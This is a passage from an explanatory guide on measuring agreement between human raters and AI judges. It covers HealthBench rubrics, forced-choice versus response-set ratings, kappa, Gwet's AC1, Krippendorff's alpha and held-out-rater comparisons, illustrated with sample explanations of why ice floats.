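There is no clear evidence for one best scale length. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items on each of three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six test sets and included chatbot answers, news summaries and possibly toxic statements. Six AI models scored the same items. For each scale, Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for an item with the models' average. They measured agreement on the scores themselves, so a model that ranked the items as people did but scored each one two points higher would still show less than full agreement.

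People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between test sets. The students' averages were highly reliable on all three scales, but an average over 12 people is much steadier than one person's score.

The experiment tested the range of numbers on a scale, not how many points it had. The students could enter fractions on every scale, so someone using 0–5 could write 3.7. The experiment also measured agreement with AI models, which could improve without the human ratings becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues cite older studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine or continuous scales than on coarse or yes/no ones.

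The experiment shows that researchers can't safely convert scores from one scale to another. For example, a model that rates an explanation 4 out of 5 may not rate it 80 out of 100. The models' own scores matched well across scales for toxicity and sentence similarity, but much less well for chatbot answers and summaries, where quality is harder to define.

### Revising the instructions

Developers can test the written instructions, or codebook, on a sample, look at where raters disagree, clarify the rules and try again. Röttger and colleagues recommend this for prescriptive tasks. Their experiment is good evidence that detailed guidelines produce more agreement than a short definition, but it compared one finished set of guidelines with one definition, so it doesn't show how much a second or third draft improves agreement.

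Revision is easier when the developer knows which rule each rater used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotation projects usually lose this information and proposes that raters record the relevant guidelines along with each label. Suppose one rater marks B down under "Every statement must be true" and another marks it up under "Prefer concrete comparisons". Their records show that the codebook needs a rule for when the two conflict. If both cite the rule about truth and still disagree, the developer should check whether one of them missed the sentence about air.

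### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses yes/no criteria to test how well AI models respond to questions about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test for Chinese medical models, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something an answer should include or avoid, and has a point value. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

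A rubric of this kind for "Why does ice float?" might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains why water expands when it freezes | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses a comparison that a child would know | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Claims that ice floats because it is cold | −5 | Not met | Not met |

A earns 5 of the 11 available points, or 45%, and B earns all 11. B never uses the word "dense", but it says that a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water, which means the same thing. A grader who required the word itself would mark the first criterion as not met, and B's score would fall to 55%.

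Physicians had similar trouble with HealthBench's criteria. To check the automatic judge, OpenAI had 186 physicians apply 34 criteria that many conversations share. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but they answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

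HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and the same range between physicians and the automatic judge. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The range is lower than Borgohain and Mariathas's 77.5%, probably because the two studies measured agreement differently.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the causes of the disagreement. Differences between physicians, such as harshness or leniency, accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced more disagreement, but the text features they tested, including a criterion's wording and length, together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

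Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians had tagged some conversations in advance as lacking context or containing ambiguous phrasing, and the odds of disagreement there were 2.55 times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were almost the same as with no uncertainty (1.01 times), possibly because the physicians agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. For explanations of ice, supplying the missing information would mean telling raters the reader's age instead of refining the definition of "clear".

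Even the missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", since 81.8% of the variation in verdicts came from neither the physician nor the criterion. But each physician judged each case only once, so the data can't separate the careless mistakes in that remainder from the considered differences of opinion. The analysis also covers just 34 criteria from one project. It suggests that rewording reasonably specific criteria won't improve agreement much, though Röttger and colleagues' control group suggests that rewording a very vague codebook could still help a lot.

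### What a checklist misses

B earned full marks on the ice rubric despite its false sentence about air, because the rubric had no criterion about air. Adding the criterion "Claims that air makes ice float", worth −4 points, would lower B's score to 64%, but it would not catch other unanticipated mistakes.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used rubrics to compare original medical answers with versions that contained hallucinations (fabricated content). HealthBench questions with more criteria produced fewer ties between the two versions, but the number of criteria had almost no correlation (+0.01) with how well the scores separated them. When the scores differed, longer rubrics favoured the original answer somewhat less often. The first few extra criteria helped, and after that the benefit levelled off. An extra criterion helps only if the two answers differ on what it measures.

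Checklists may also favour longer answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 70% described content to include and 30% content to avoid. When most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, an answer that mentions more has more chances to score. A criterion against padding could help offset this, but the rubric's author would have to agree that padding matters.

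The same study shows how much a rubric depends on its purpose. When the researchers removed the criteria about seeking or referring to care in one analysis, 247 summaries had no criteria left for accuracy or completeness. Advice to see a doctor may be essential in a conversation with a worried patient and less important in a search summary, but the criteria alone can't establish how much it matters in each case.

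*GAPS* (2025) raises a related objection to HealthBench, which is that physicians chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, or linking them to medical evidence. *GAPS* proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. A check of HealthBench Professional, a smaller companion test, suggests that experts' criteria mostly match the guidelines anyway. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) sorted its 1,135 criteria with the help of an AI model and some manual checking:

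| Relation to clinical guidelines | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 |
| The criterion is not medical, such as one about formatting | 150 |

Guidelines support 89% of the medical criteria, or 86% after allowing for sorting errors. That answers part of the objection, at least for this version of the test. It doesn't justify the point values, because a guideline may support two criteria without indicating that one deserves twice as many points as the other.

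*ClinConsensus* uses exactly 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. This stops a weak answer from earning credit for a few easy items, but an answer that meets nine criteria scores the same as one that meets none. A false statement still doesn't lower the score if none of the 30 criteria covers it.

### What a forced choice hides

Yes/no criteria and pairwise choices have another weakness. They are *forced choices*, so a rater who thinks both options are reasonable must still pick one. A *response set* instead lets the rater mark every option that could reasonably apply. Guerdan and colleagues built a model of how a rater's considered view becomes the answer in the data.

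Take the question "Is B a good explanation for a ten-year-old?", with the options Yes and No. In the model, a rater starts with a stable response set, which contains every option they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Here it can be Yes only, No only, or both. Error may then change the set, for example if the rater misses the sentence about air. Finally, the forced choice reduces the set to one option. For a whole population of raters, the model is

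O = F(Eθ*)

where θ* lists the share of raters who hold each stable set. The matrix E gives the probability that a rater with a certain stable set will report that set or a different one. The matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a certain reported set will pick Yes or No. O is the final share of Yes and No answers, and it is the only part that appears in ordinary rating data.

The model assumes that raters who hold the same stable set for an item are equally likely to make any given error, and that raters who report the same set pick from it with the same probabilities. Real raters differ in both ways. Ines reads faster than Ruth and may miss more, and a strict rater may answer No when in doubt while a generous one answers Yes. Guerdan and colleagues make these assumptions to keep the model simple and acknowledge that the second may not hold in practice.

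Even with these assumptions, very different populations can produce the same data. Suppose that raters who find both answers reasonable pick Yes half the time:

| Population | Yes only | No only | Both | Error | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 60% | 40% | 0% | None | 60% Yes, 40% No |
| Flexible | 40% | 20% | 40% | None | 60% Yes, 40% No |
| Careless | 50% | 50% | 0% | One in five "No" raters misses the sentence about air and answers Yes | 60% Yes, 40% No |

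Yes gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in the Flexible population and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 in the Careless population. The difference matters if a developer wants to show an explanation only when at least 70% of readers would accept it. B would meet that threshold in the Flexible population, where 80% would accept it, but not in the Firm population, where only 60% would.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even if raters never make errors, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only when the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every set a rater might hold has its own option. With three possible sets and two options, many different mixtures of sets fit the same answers. Ten thousand more raters would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which mixture produced it. Knowing exactly how undecided raters choose wouldn't help either, since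 the Firm and Flexible populations follow the same rule.

The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "Maybe", which the instructions define as "both Yes and No are reasonable". The Flexible population would then answer 40% Yes, 20% No and 40% Maybe, while the Firm and Careless populations would both still answer 60% Yes and 40% No. Better options can separate flexible raters from firm ones, but telling careless raters from firm ones takes other evidence, such as a second rating or a known answer.

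### Choosing an automatic judge

Forced choices can also make the wrong automatic judge look best. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' examples, people and two AI judges each respond to the same item many times, with two options to choose from:

| | First only | Second only | Both | Pick when both are reasonable | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | Second | 40% first, 60% second |
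| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | First | 50% first, 50% second |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | First | 40% first, 60% second |

Judge W's response sets match people's exactly, but it chooses differently from them in doubtful cases. Judge Z's response sets are very different from people's, and it accepts the second option every time. Someone who compares only the forced choices will conclude that Judge Z is perfect and Judge W is not.

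Guerdan and colleagues measured the practical effect of this using existing human ratings of properties such as toxicity, relevance and fluency. They selected judges by several measures of agreement, then tested how well each of them decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs had a certain property. The 34% shortfall they first reported came from toxicity ratings and five AI models. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It finds that judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

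Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in this experiment because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate β for the AI models by asking each question both as a forced choice and as a response set. In a version of the study with eight models, the estimates for the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. For people, they tried a range of values based on the models' results.

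The size of the problem therefore depends on how often people see more than one reasonable answer, which the experiment did not measure. Choosing judges by how well they matched the majority vote led to worse choices even at low values of β. Comparing the full split of human answers with the judge's worked nearly as well as using response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Using response sets led to the better choices throughout.

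Guerdan and colleagues also simulated careless raters. The raters' errors had little effect on which judge ranked best, because every judge was compared against the same flawed human ratings. But errors that leaned towards one option badly distorted estimates of how common a property was. If raters tend to miss false sentences, a developer might still pick the right judge from their ratings but greatly underestimate how many explanations contain false sentences.

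Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers who already have forced-choice data ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample. Developers can use the sample to learn how raters choose when they find several options reasonable, then estimate response sets for the rest of the data. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having every response set. The method is most practical with few options. A 1-to-5 scale has 31 possible response sets, and some of the datasets had only eight ratings per item, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced that scale to two categories, 4–5 and 1–3.

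## Agreement statistics and what they hide

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to calculate and explain, but it includes items on which raters agree by chance. The physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria agreed on 77.5% of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.

Agreement coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa correct for chance, so 0 means raters agreed no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Many studies leave them out. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a survey in which only 18% of 135 papers analyzed agreement at all.

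### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who sort items into categories:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each rater gave as many passes and fails as before but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. For the HealthBench physicians it is roughly (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646), or 0.36.

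Suppose Jonas and Ruth mark two sets of 100 explanations as pass or fail. One set is mixed in quality, and the other is mostly good.

| Set | Both pass | Only Jonas passes | Only Ruth passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Mostly good | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the mixed set, each rater passes half of the explanations. By chance they would both pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and both fail another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.80. In the mostly good set, each rater passes 95%. By chance they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both fail 0.25%, so pₑ is 0.905. Their actual agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.005 ÷ 0.095 = −0.05.

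Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, because the raters agreed equally often both times. But the low value does reflect a real problem, because Jonas and Ruth each failed five explanations in the mostly good set and never the same one. A developer would get the same 95% pass rate from either rater but could not rely on either to find the bad explanations.

Kappa is also unstable when one category is rare. If one of Ruth's five fails had been for an explanation that Jonas also failed, kappa would have been 0.16. If one rater passes everything, kappa is 0 even if the other passes 99%, because pₒ then equals pₑ. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, where kappa was 0.000 for some subsets because one annotator always chose the more common label.

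### Gwet's alternative

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 that skewed ratings affect much less. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For two categories this is

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average pass rate of the two raters. In the mixed set, pₑ is again 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80. In the mostly good set, pₑ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905 = 0.89.

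Kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ so much because they estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa's estimate treats every rating as a random draw. AC1 counts only agreement that comes from guessing, and assumes that raters guess often when ratings split evenly and rarely when nearly all ratings are the same. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains that when two raters have the same pass rate, AC1's estimate equals the probability that two randomly drawn ratings disagree, while kappa's equals the probability that they agree. In the example, these probabilities are 0.095 and 0.905.

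Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Their own data give a reason for caution, because they show that AC1 can be high when raters agree through lack of expertise. Three evaluators sorted 57 medical trials by design, and all three chose the same design for 72% of them. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. But Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators tended to choose the most common design because they lacked the expertise to recognise the less common ones.

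AC1 has the same drawback. Jonas and Ruth score 0.89 even though they never failed the same explanation. The table of counts shows their high agreement on passes and their complete lack of agreement on fails. When there are too many categories or raters for a table, researchers can at least report the raw agreement next to the coefficient, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

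### Ordered scores and larger panels

On a 1-to-5 scale, a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5, but ordinary kappa counts both pairs as complete disagreements. *Weighted kappa* counts each disagreement by the gap between the scores (linear weights) or the gap squared (quadratic weights). Jonas's 2 and Ruth's 4 for explanation B would count as 2 with linear weights and 4 with quadratic weights, while neighbouring scores count as 1 with either. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

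Weighting doesn't solve the problem of skewed ratings. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) studies AI systems that extract legal reasoning from court judgments. In some of its ratings, one score made up the great majority, so small changes could change weighted kappa a lot, even pushing it below zero. On a measure where the counts were well spread, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic ones.

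*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the same idea to any number of raters and to data with missing ratings:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same output. Dₑ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses a distance to suit the scale. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores with equal steps, the distance is the squared difference. For scores that are only ranked, the distance depends on how many of the dataset's ratings lie between the two scores. Alpha can also compare a rater's scores with the same rater's earlier ones. For the 100 pass/fail ratings, alpha gives 0.80 and −0.05, almost the same results as kappa.

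The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates reliability as a share of variance, which is how classical test theory defines it. Some versions measure consistency, which ignores a constant difference between raters, and others measure absolute agreement, which counts it. If Jonas scores four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Ruth scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.77 for absolute agreement. Versions also differ in whether the same raters score everything, whether those raters stand for a larger population, and whether the ICC describes one rater or the average of a panel. As Geijer and colleagues warn, nobody can interpret an ICC without knowing which version it is.

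All these coefficients reduce a panel to one number, which can hide a split between groups of raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed SummEval, a set of news summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. Alpha among the crowdworkers was about 0.5 for each of four qualities, while among the experts it ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.80 for factual consistency. Between experts and crowdworkers it never exceeded 0.25, which shows that the standard partly shared within each group differed between the groups.

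### Close scores with an alpha near zero

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three senior law students to compare GPT-5.4's reasoning about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights with the court's own. The students marked whether each of the four steps in the standard legal test was present, and scored how comprehensive each step was and how concise the whole answer was.

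| Rating | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Step present or absent | 97% identical | κ = 0.14 |
| Comprehensiveness, 1–5 | 87% within one point | α = 0.09 |
| Conciseness, 1–5 | 91% within one point | α = 0.11 |

Raina and colleagues call the low coefficients an artifact because nearly every step was present and most scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. This explanation is reasonable for the first row, where the students disagreed on only 11 of 240 judgments, but less convincing for the scores. Two people choosing between 4 and 5 by coin toss would always be within one point of each other, so 87% agreement within one point is weak evidence of a shared standard. An alpha of 0.09 means that scores for the same piece of reasoning were only slightly closer together than scores picked at random from the whole set.

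The scores may still be good enough to compare prompts. Raina and colleagues gave the model three prompts, and all three students ranked them in the same order. Three random rankings would all match one time in 36. Averaging each prompt's scores over 20 cases could cancel out much of the noise in the individual scores. The ratings are therefore some evidence about which prompt works best, but very little about which particular answer is better.

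### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Researchers often describe coefficients in words using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. It labels values up to 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Others use a single threshold. Zec and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as high agreement, while Haldar and Hockenmaier describe 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold.

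On the Landis and Koch scale, Jonas and Ruth's agreement on the mostly good explanations is "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Geijer and colleagues consider the labels inappropriate for AC1. They also advise against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms, because kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is.

Like reliability in general, these coefficients also depend on which outputs are rated. Adding a few terrible explanations to a set will usually raise alpha and the ICC, even though the raters are no better at judging the other explanations. A coefficient can also be high because all the raters scored the same wrong property. If the task asks for readers' own opinions, a low value may reflect real differences of opinion.

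The agreement a developer needs depends on the decision. Rejecting a single answer based on one rating requires far more agreement than comparing two models over a thousand answers. The number of raters per answer also matters, because an average can be reliable even when individual ratings are not.

### The reliability of an average

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters, R, from the reliability of a single rater, r:

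R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the definition of reliability as true-value variance divided by total variance. If the true-value variance is 1 and one rater's error variance is 1.5, that rater's reliability is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4. Averaging six raters with independent errors divides the error variance by six, to 0.25, and raises reliability to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. The formula gives the same answer, (6 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

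| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first few extra raters help most. Going from one rater to six doubles reliability, but another eight add only 0.10.

The formula treats raters as interchangeable and counts every difference between them as error, including genuine disagreement. If half of all readers score explanation B like Jonas and half like Ruth, a large panel's average will be very close to 3 every time. That average would be highly reliable, even though no reader gave B a 3.

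### Comparing a judge with people

Averaging also complicates the usual test of an automatic judge. Researchers often compare two numbers, the judge's agreement with the panel's average and people's agreement with each other. The average is steadier than any one person's ratings, so the judge has an easier target. If two people's scores correlate at r, and everyone's errors are independent and equally large, one more person's scores will correlate with the panel's average at

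√(r × R)

If six raters correlate with each other at r = 0.4, their average has a reliability of 0.8. A judge as good as one more person would correlate with that average at √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57, and would seem to beat the people because 0.57 is higher than their correlation with each other.

In the legal study, Raina and colleagues found that three AI judges' comprehensiveness scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average, and concluded that the judges were not a valid substitute for people. But if the students' alpha of 0.09 is a fair estimate of the correlation between any two students, a fourth student would correlate with that average at only about 0.14. The estimate is rough, because alpha also falls when some students are stricter than others, which doesn't affect a correlation. Still, the data don't show that the judges did worse than another student would have.

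The judges also agreed with each other much more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41. Raina and colleagues attribute this to a pattern that the models share. But the models may simply be less erratic than the students, and agreement among the judges is consistent with both explanations.

*GDPval* compares the judge with individual experts, which is a harder target. A verdict scores 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human professional's work is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time and with the judge 65.7% of the time.

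Neither figure corrects for chance. The paper argues that kappa and alpha apply less directly to verdicts on an ordered scale, but weighted kappa and ordinal alpha exist for such scales. Haldar and Hockenmaier used ordinal alpha on a chatbot test called MT-Bench, where raters also chose one answer, the other, or a tie. Human accuracy was 82.7%, but alpha was only 0.48. Part of that gap may arise because accuracy was measured against the majority vote.

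If *GDPval*'s experts had chosen by coin toss, they would have agreed 50% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the experts got about 42% of the way to perfect agreement, and the judge about 31%. The true chance level varies from model to model because it depends on how often each model's work wins. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work usually lost and was easier to tell from a professional's. If two graders each picked the professional's work 90% of the time at random, they would agree on 82% of comparisons.

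The same uncertainty applies to the 96.2% agreement between experts and the judge in the newer *MKA* benchmark, where graders mark each criterion as pass or fail. Kappa would be 0.92 if half of the criteria passed, and 0.60 if 95% did.

### Agreement by level of consensus

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests how the choice of comparison affects the verdict on a judge. It reanalyses three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of computer code. In another, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, described what changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code.

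He and colleagues sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. For commit messages, high consensus means six identical scores, partial consensus means a spread of one point, and low consensus means a wider spread. They used different rules for the other sets because those had different numbers of raters. The table gives ordinal alpha among the human raters, with each group's share of the items in brackets.

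| Quality | All items | High consensus | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: adequate content | 0.75 | 1.00 (42%) | 0.54 (50%) | 0.01 (8%) |
| Message: what changed | 0.57 | 1.00 (9%) | 0.76 (47%) | 0.24 (45%) |
| Message: why it changed | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

Alpha has to fall from left to right because He and colleagues used agreement to form the groups. The shares are more informative. Half of the messages had scores at least two points apart, on a scale from 0 to 4, for how well they explain a change, even though an alpha of 0.69 sounds like fairly broad agreement.

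### The held-out person

For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues compared people with the same kind of target as the judge. They held out one rater and paired that rater's score for each item with the median of the others' scores. They repeated this for every rater and calculated one alpha from all the pairs. The judges in the table are the ones that did best in the original studies: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

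| Items | Judge with panel's median | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java, all | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Summary content, Python, all | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| What changed, all | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Why it changed, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Why it changed, low consensus | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability, all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

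The judges seem to score higher than people's agreement with each other on readability and on why the code changed. When all items are included, they score lower than a held-out person on every quality, although the shortfall on readability is small enough to be chance. The formula √(r × R) predicts most of the difference between the two human columns. It gives 0.40 for readability, exactly the measured value, 0.70 for what changed (measured 0.65), and 0.80 for why (measured 0.78). These checks are only approximate, because the formula is for correlations and averages, not alphas and medians.

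On messages with low consensus about why the code changed, GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. He et al. also treated GPT-4 as one more rater and averaged its agreement with each person. By this measure, GPT-4 had a small but statistically clear lead of 0.07 on those messages, but people led by 0.04 across all messages.

A second panel is an even stronger comparison than one held-out person. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score how relevant documents were to search queries. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with a human panel's average grades, compared with 0.77 for a second, independent panel. Relevance to a query is narrower than the quality of an explanation, so this doesn't show that AI judges can replace a panel for explanations.

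### The selection effect on contested items

The held-out comparison did not remove every apparent win. On the summaries whose content people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the panel's median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, compared with 0.02 and −0.02 for the held-out person, an apparent lead of 0.43 in both languages.

Such a lead can arise from the way He and colleagues chose these summaries. They counted a summary as contested when its three raters gave three different scores. Suppose the scores are 1, 3 and 5. The rater who gave a 1 is three points from the median of the other two scores, which is 4, and the rater who gave a 5 is three points from the others' median of 2. Only the rater who gave a 3 matches the others' median. A judge that answered 3 without reading the summary would match the panel's median exactly. The raters look bad because the summaries were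 selected for the raters' disagreement, while the judge's score played no part in the selection.

To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place. They held out one of the three raters, and a summary now counted as contested if the other two disagreed. The held-out person then had the same advantage as an AI judge, since their scores played no part in the selection. They compared this person and GPT-4-turbo with the same two raters on the same summaries:

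| "Judge" | Lead over people, Java | Lead over people, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out person | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary rater seemed to outperform people by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo did, so GPT-4-turbo's lead on contested items is not evidence that an AI judges them better than people do.

The six-rater panel for commit messages allowed a different check, in which three raters decided which messages were contested and the other three provided the scores for comparison. GPT-4's lead in explaining why the code changed averaged only 0.03 across all 20 ways to choose the first three.

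### Newer judges and a single score

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found no consistent improvement over the older judges. Opus 4.8 agreed with human raters more than GPT-4 did on how well messages described what changed (0.54 against 0.41), but less on how well they explained why (0.60 against 0.75). The tests used the original studies' prompts, which may not suit the newer models. Because the human scores are the only standard here, lower agreement could also mean that a newer model detected faults the raters missed.

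Skewed scores also distort some of these results. Opus 4.8's alpha was −0.03 on the messages where all six people gave identical scores for the reason behind the change. He et al. attribute such low values to skewed scores, which also gave Jonas and Ruth a kappa of −0.05.

One system, CodeVisionary, did better than a typical person on readability, reaching 0.52 compared with 0.40 for a held-out person. Its several AI agents score an item separately and then negotiate. Its lead was statistically clear in a further check where the other eight raters formed the consensus groups. Negotiation may produce a score closer to a panel's average than to one person's opinion, so the result doesn't show that CodeVisionary is better than people at identifying readable code.

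Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), proposed by He and colleagues, is a single score for ranking many judges. It uses three average distances for each item: between people (C), between the judge and people (D), and between a random scorer and people (Dᵣ). The random scorer ignores the item but uses each score as often as people do. Each item's weight, w, is Dᵣ − C, or 0 if that is negative.

HCA = Σ w(Dᵣ − D) ÷ Σ w(Dᵣ − C)

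A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and a judge as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. He and colleagues give an example in which people use all five scores equally often overall:

| People's scores | C | Dᵣ | Weight | Judge's score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not used |

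The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. On the real commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for what changed and 0.87 for why.

The item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 has no effect on the result. Between 4% and 34% of the real items dropped out this way, depending on the quality rated. HCA therefore measures a judge mainly on items where people agree, and a judge with a high score could still be useless on explanations like A and B. He and colleagues recommend reporting contested items separately and keeping human reviewers for them.

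## Training raters to a shared standard

A developer whose raters disagree can rewrite the rubric or train the raters to apply the existing one. For workplace assessment, psychologists have studied *frame-of-reference training* more than any other kind. Raters practise on examples and compare their scores with target scores set by experts, so that everyone learns what each score means.

Two psychologists proposed this method in 1981 because earlier training had given inconsistent results. That training warned raters about common faults, such as leniency or using only the middle of the scale. But Ines can't learn what a 3 looks like from a warning against leniency, and she might respond by taking a point off everything.

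### How the training works

For explanations of why ice floats, a session could go like this:

1. The trainer divides quality into dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and memorability, and explains what each one covers.
2. The trainer goes through the anchors, which are examples or descriptions fixed to a score. For accuracy, a 5 might mean no false statements and a 3 might mean one.
3. The raters each score a new explanation on their own.
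4. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a board, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer reveals the target score for each dimension and explains the reasons for it.

Suppose the raters practise on this explanation:

> Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, just as a cork is. It is less dense because freezing packs its molecules closer together.

Ines gives it a 5 for accuracy, while Jonas and Ruth each give it a 3. The target is 3 because one sentence is false. Packing the molecules closer together would make ice denser. Ines missed this error, as she missed the false sentence about air in explanation B. From the feedback, she learns to check each reason an explanation gives.

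Research on this training usually defines accuracy as closeness to the target scores. Matching the target means a rater is right if the score depends on physics, but only that the rater agrees with the experts if it depends on how memorable the cork is. Those experts may have disagreed among themselves before they settled on a score.

### Evidence from workplace assessment

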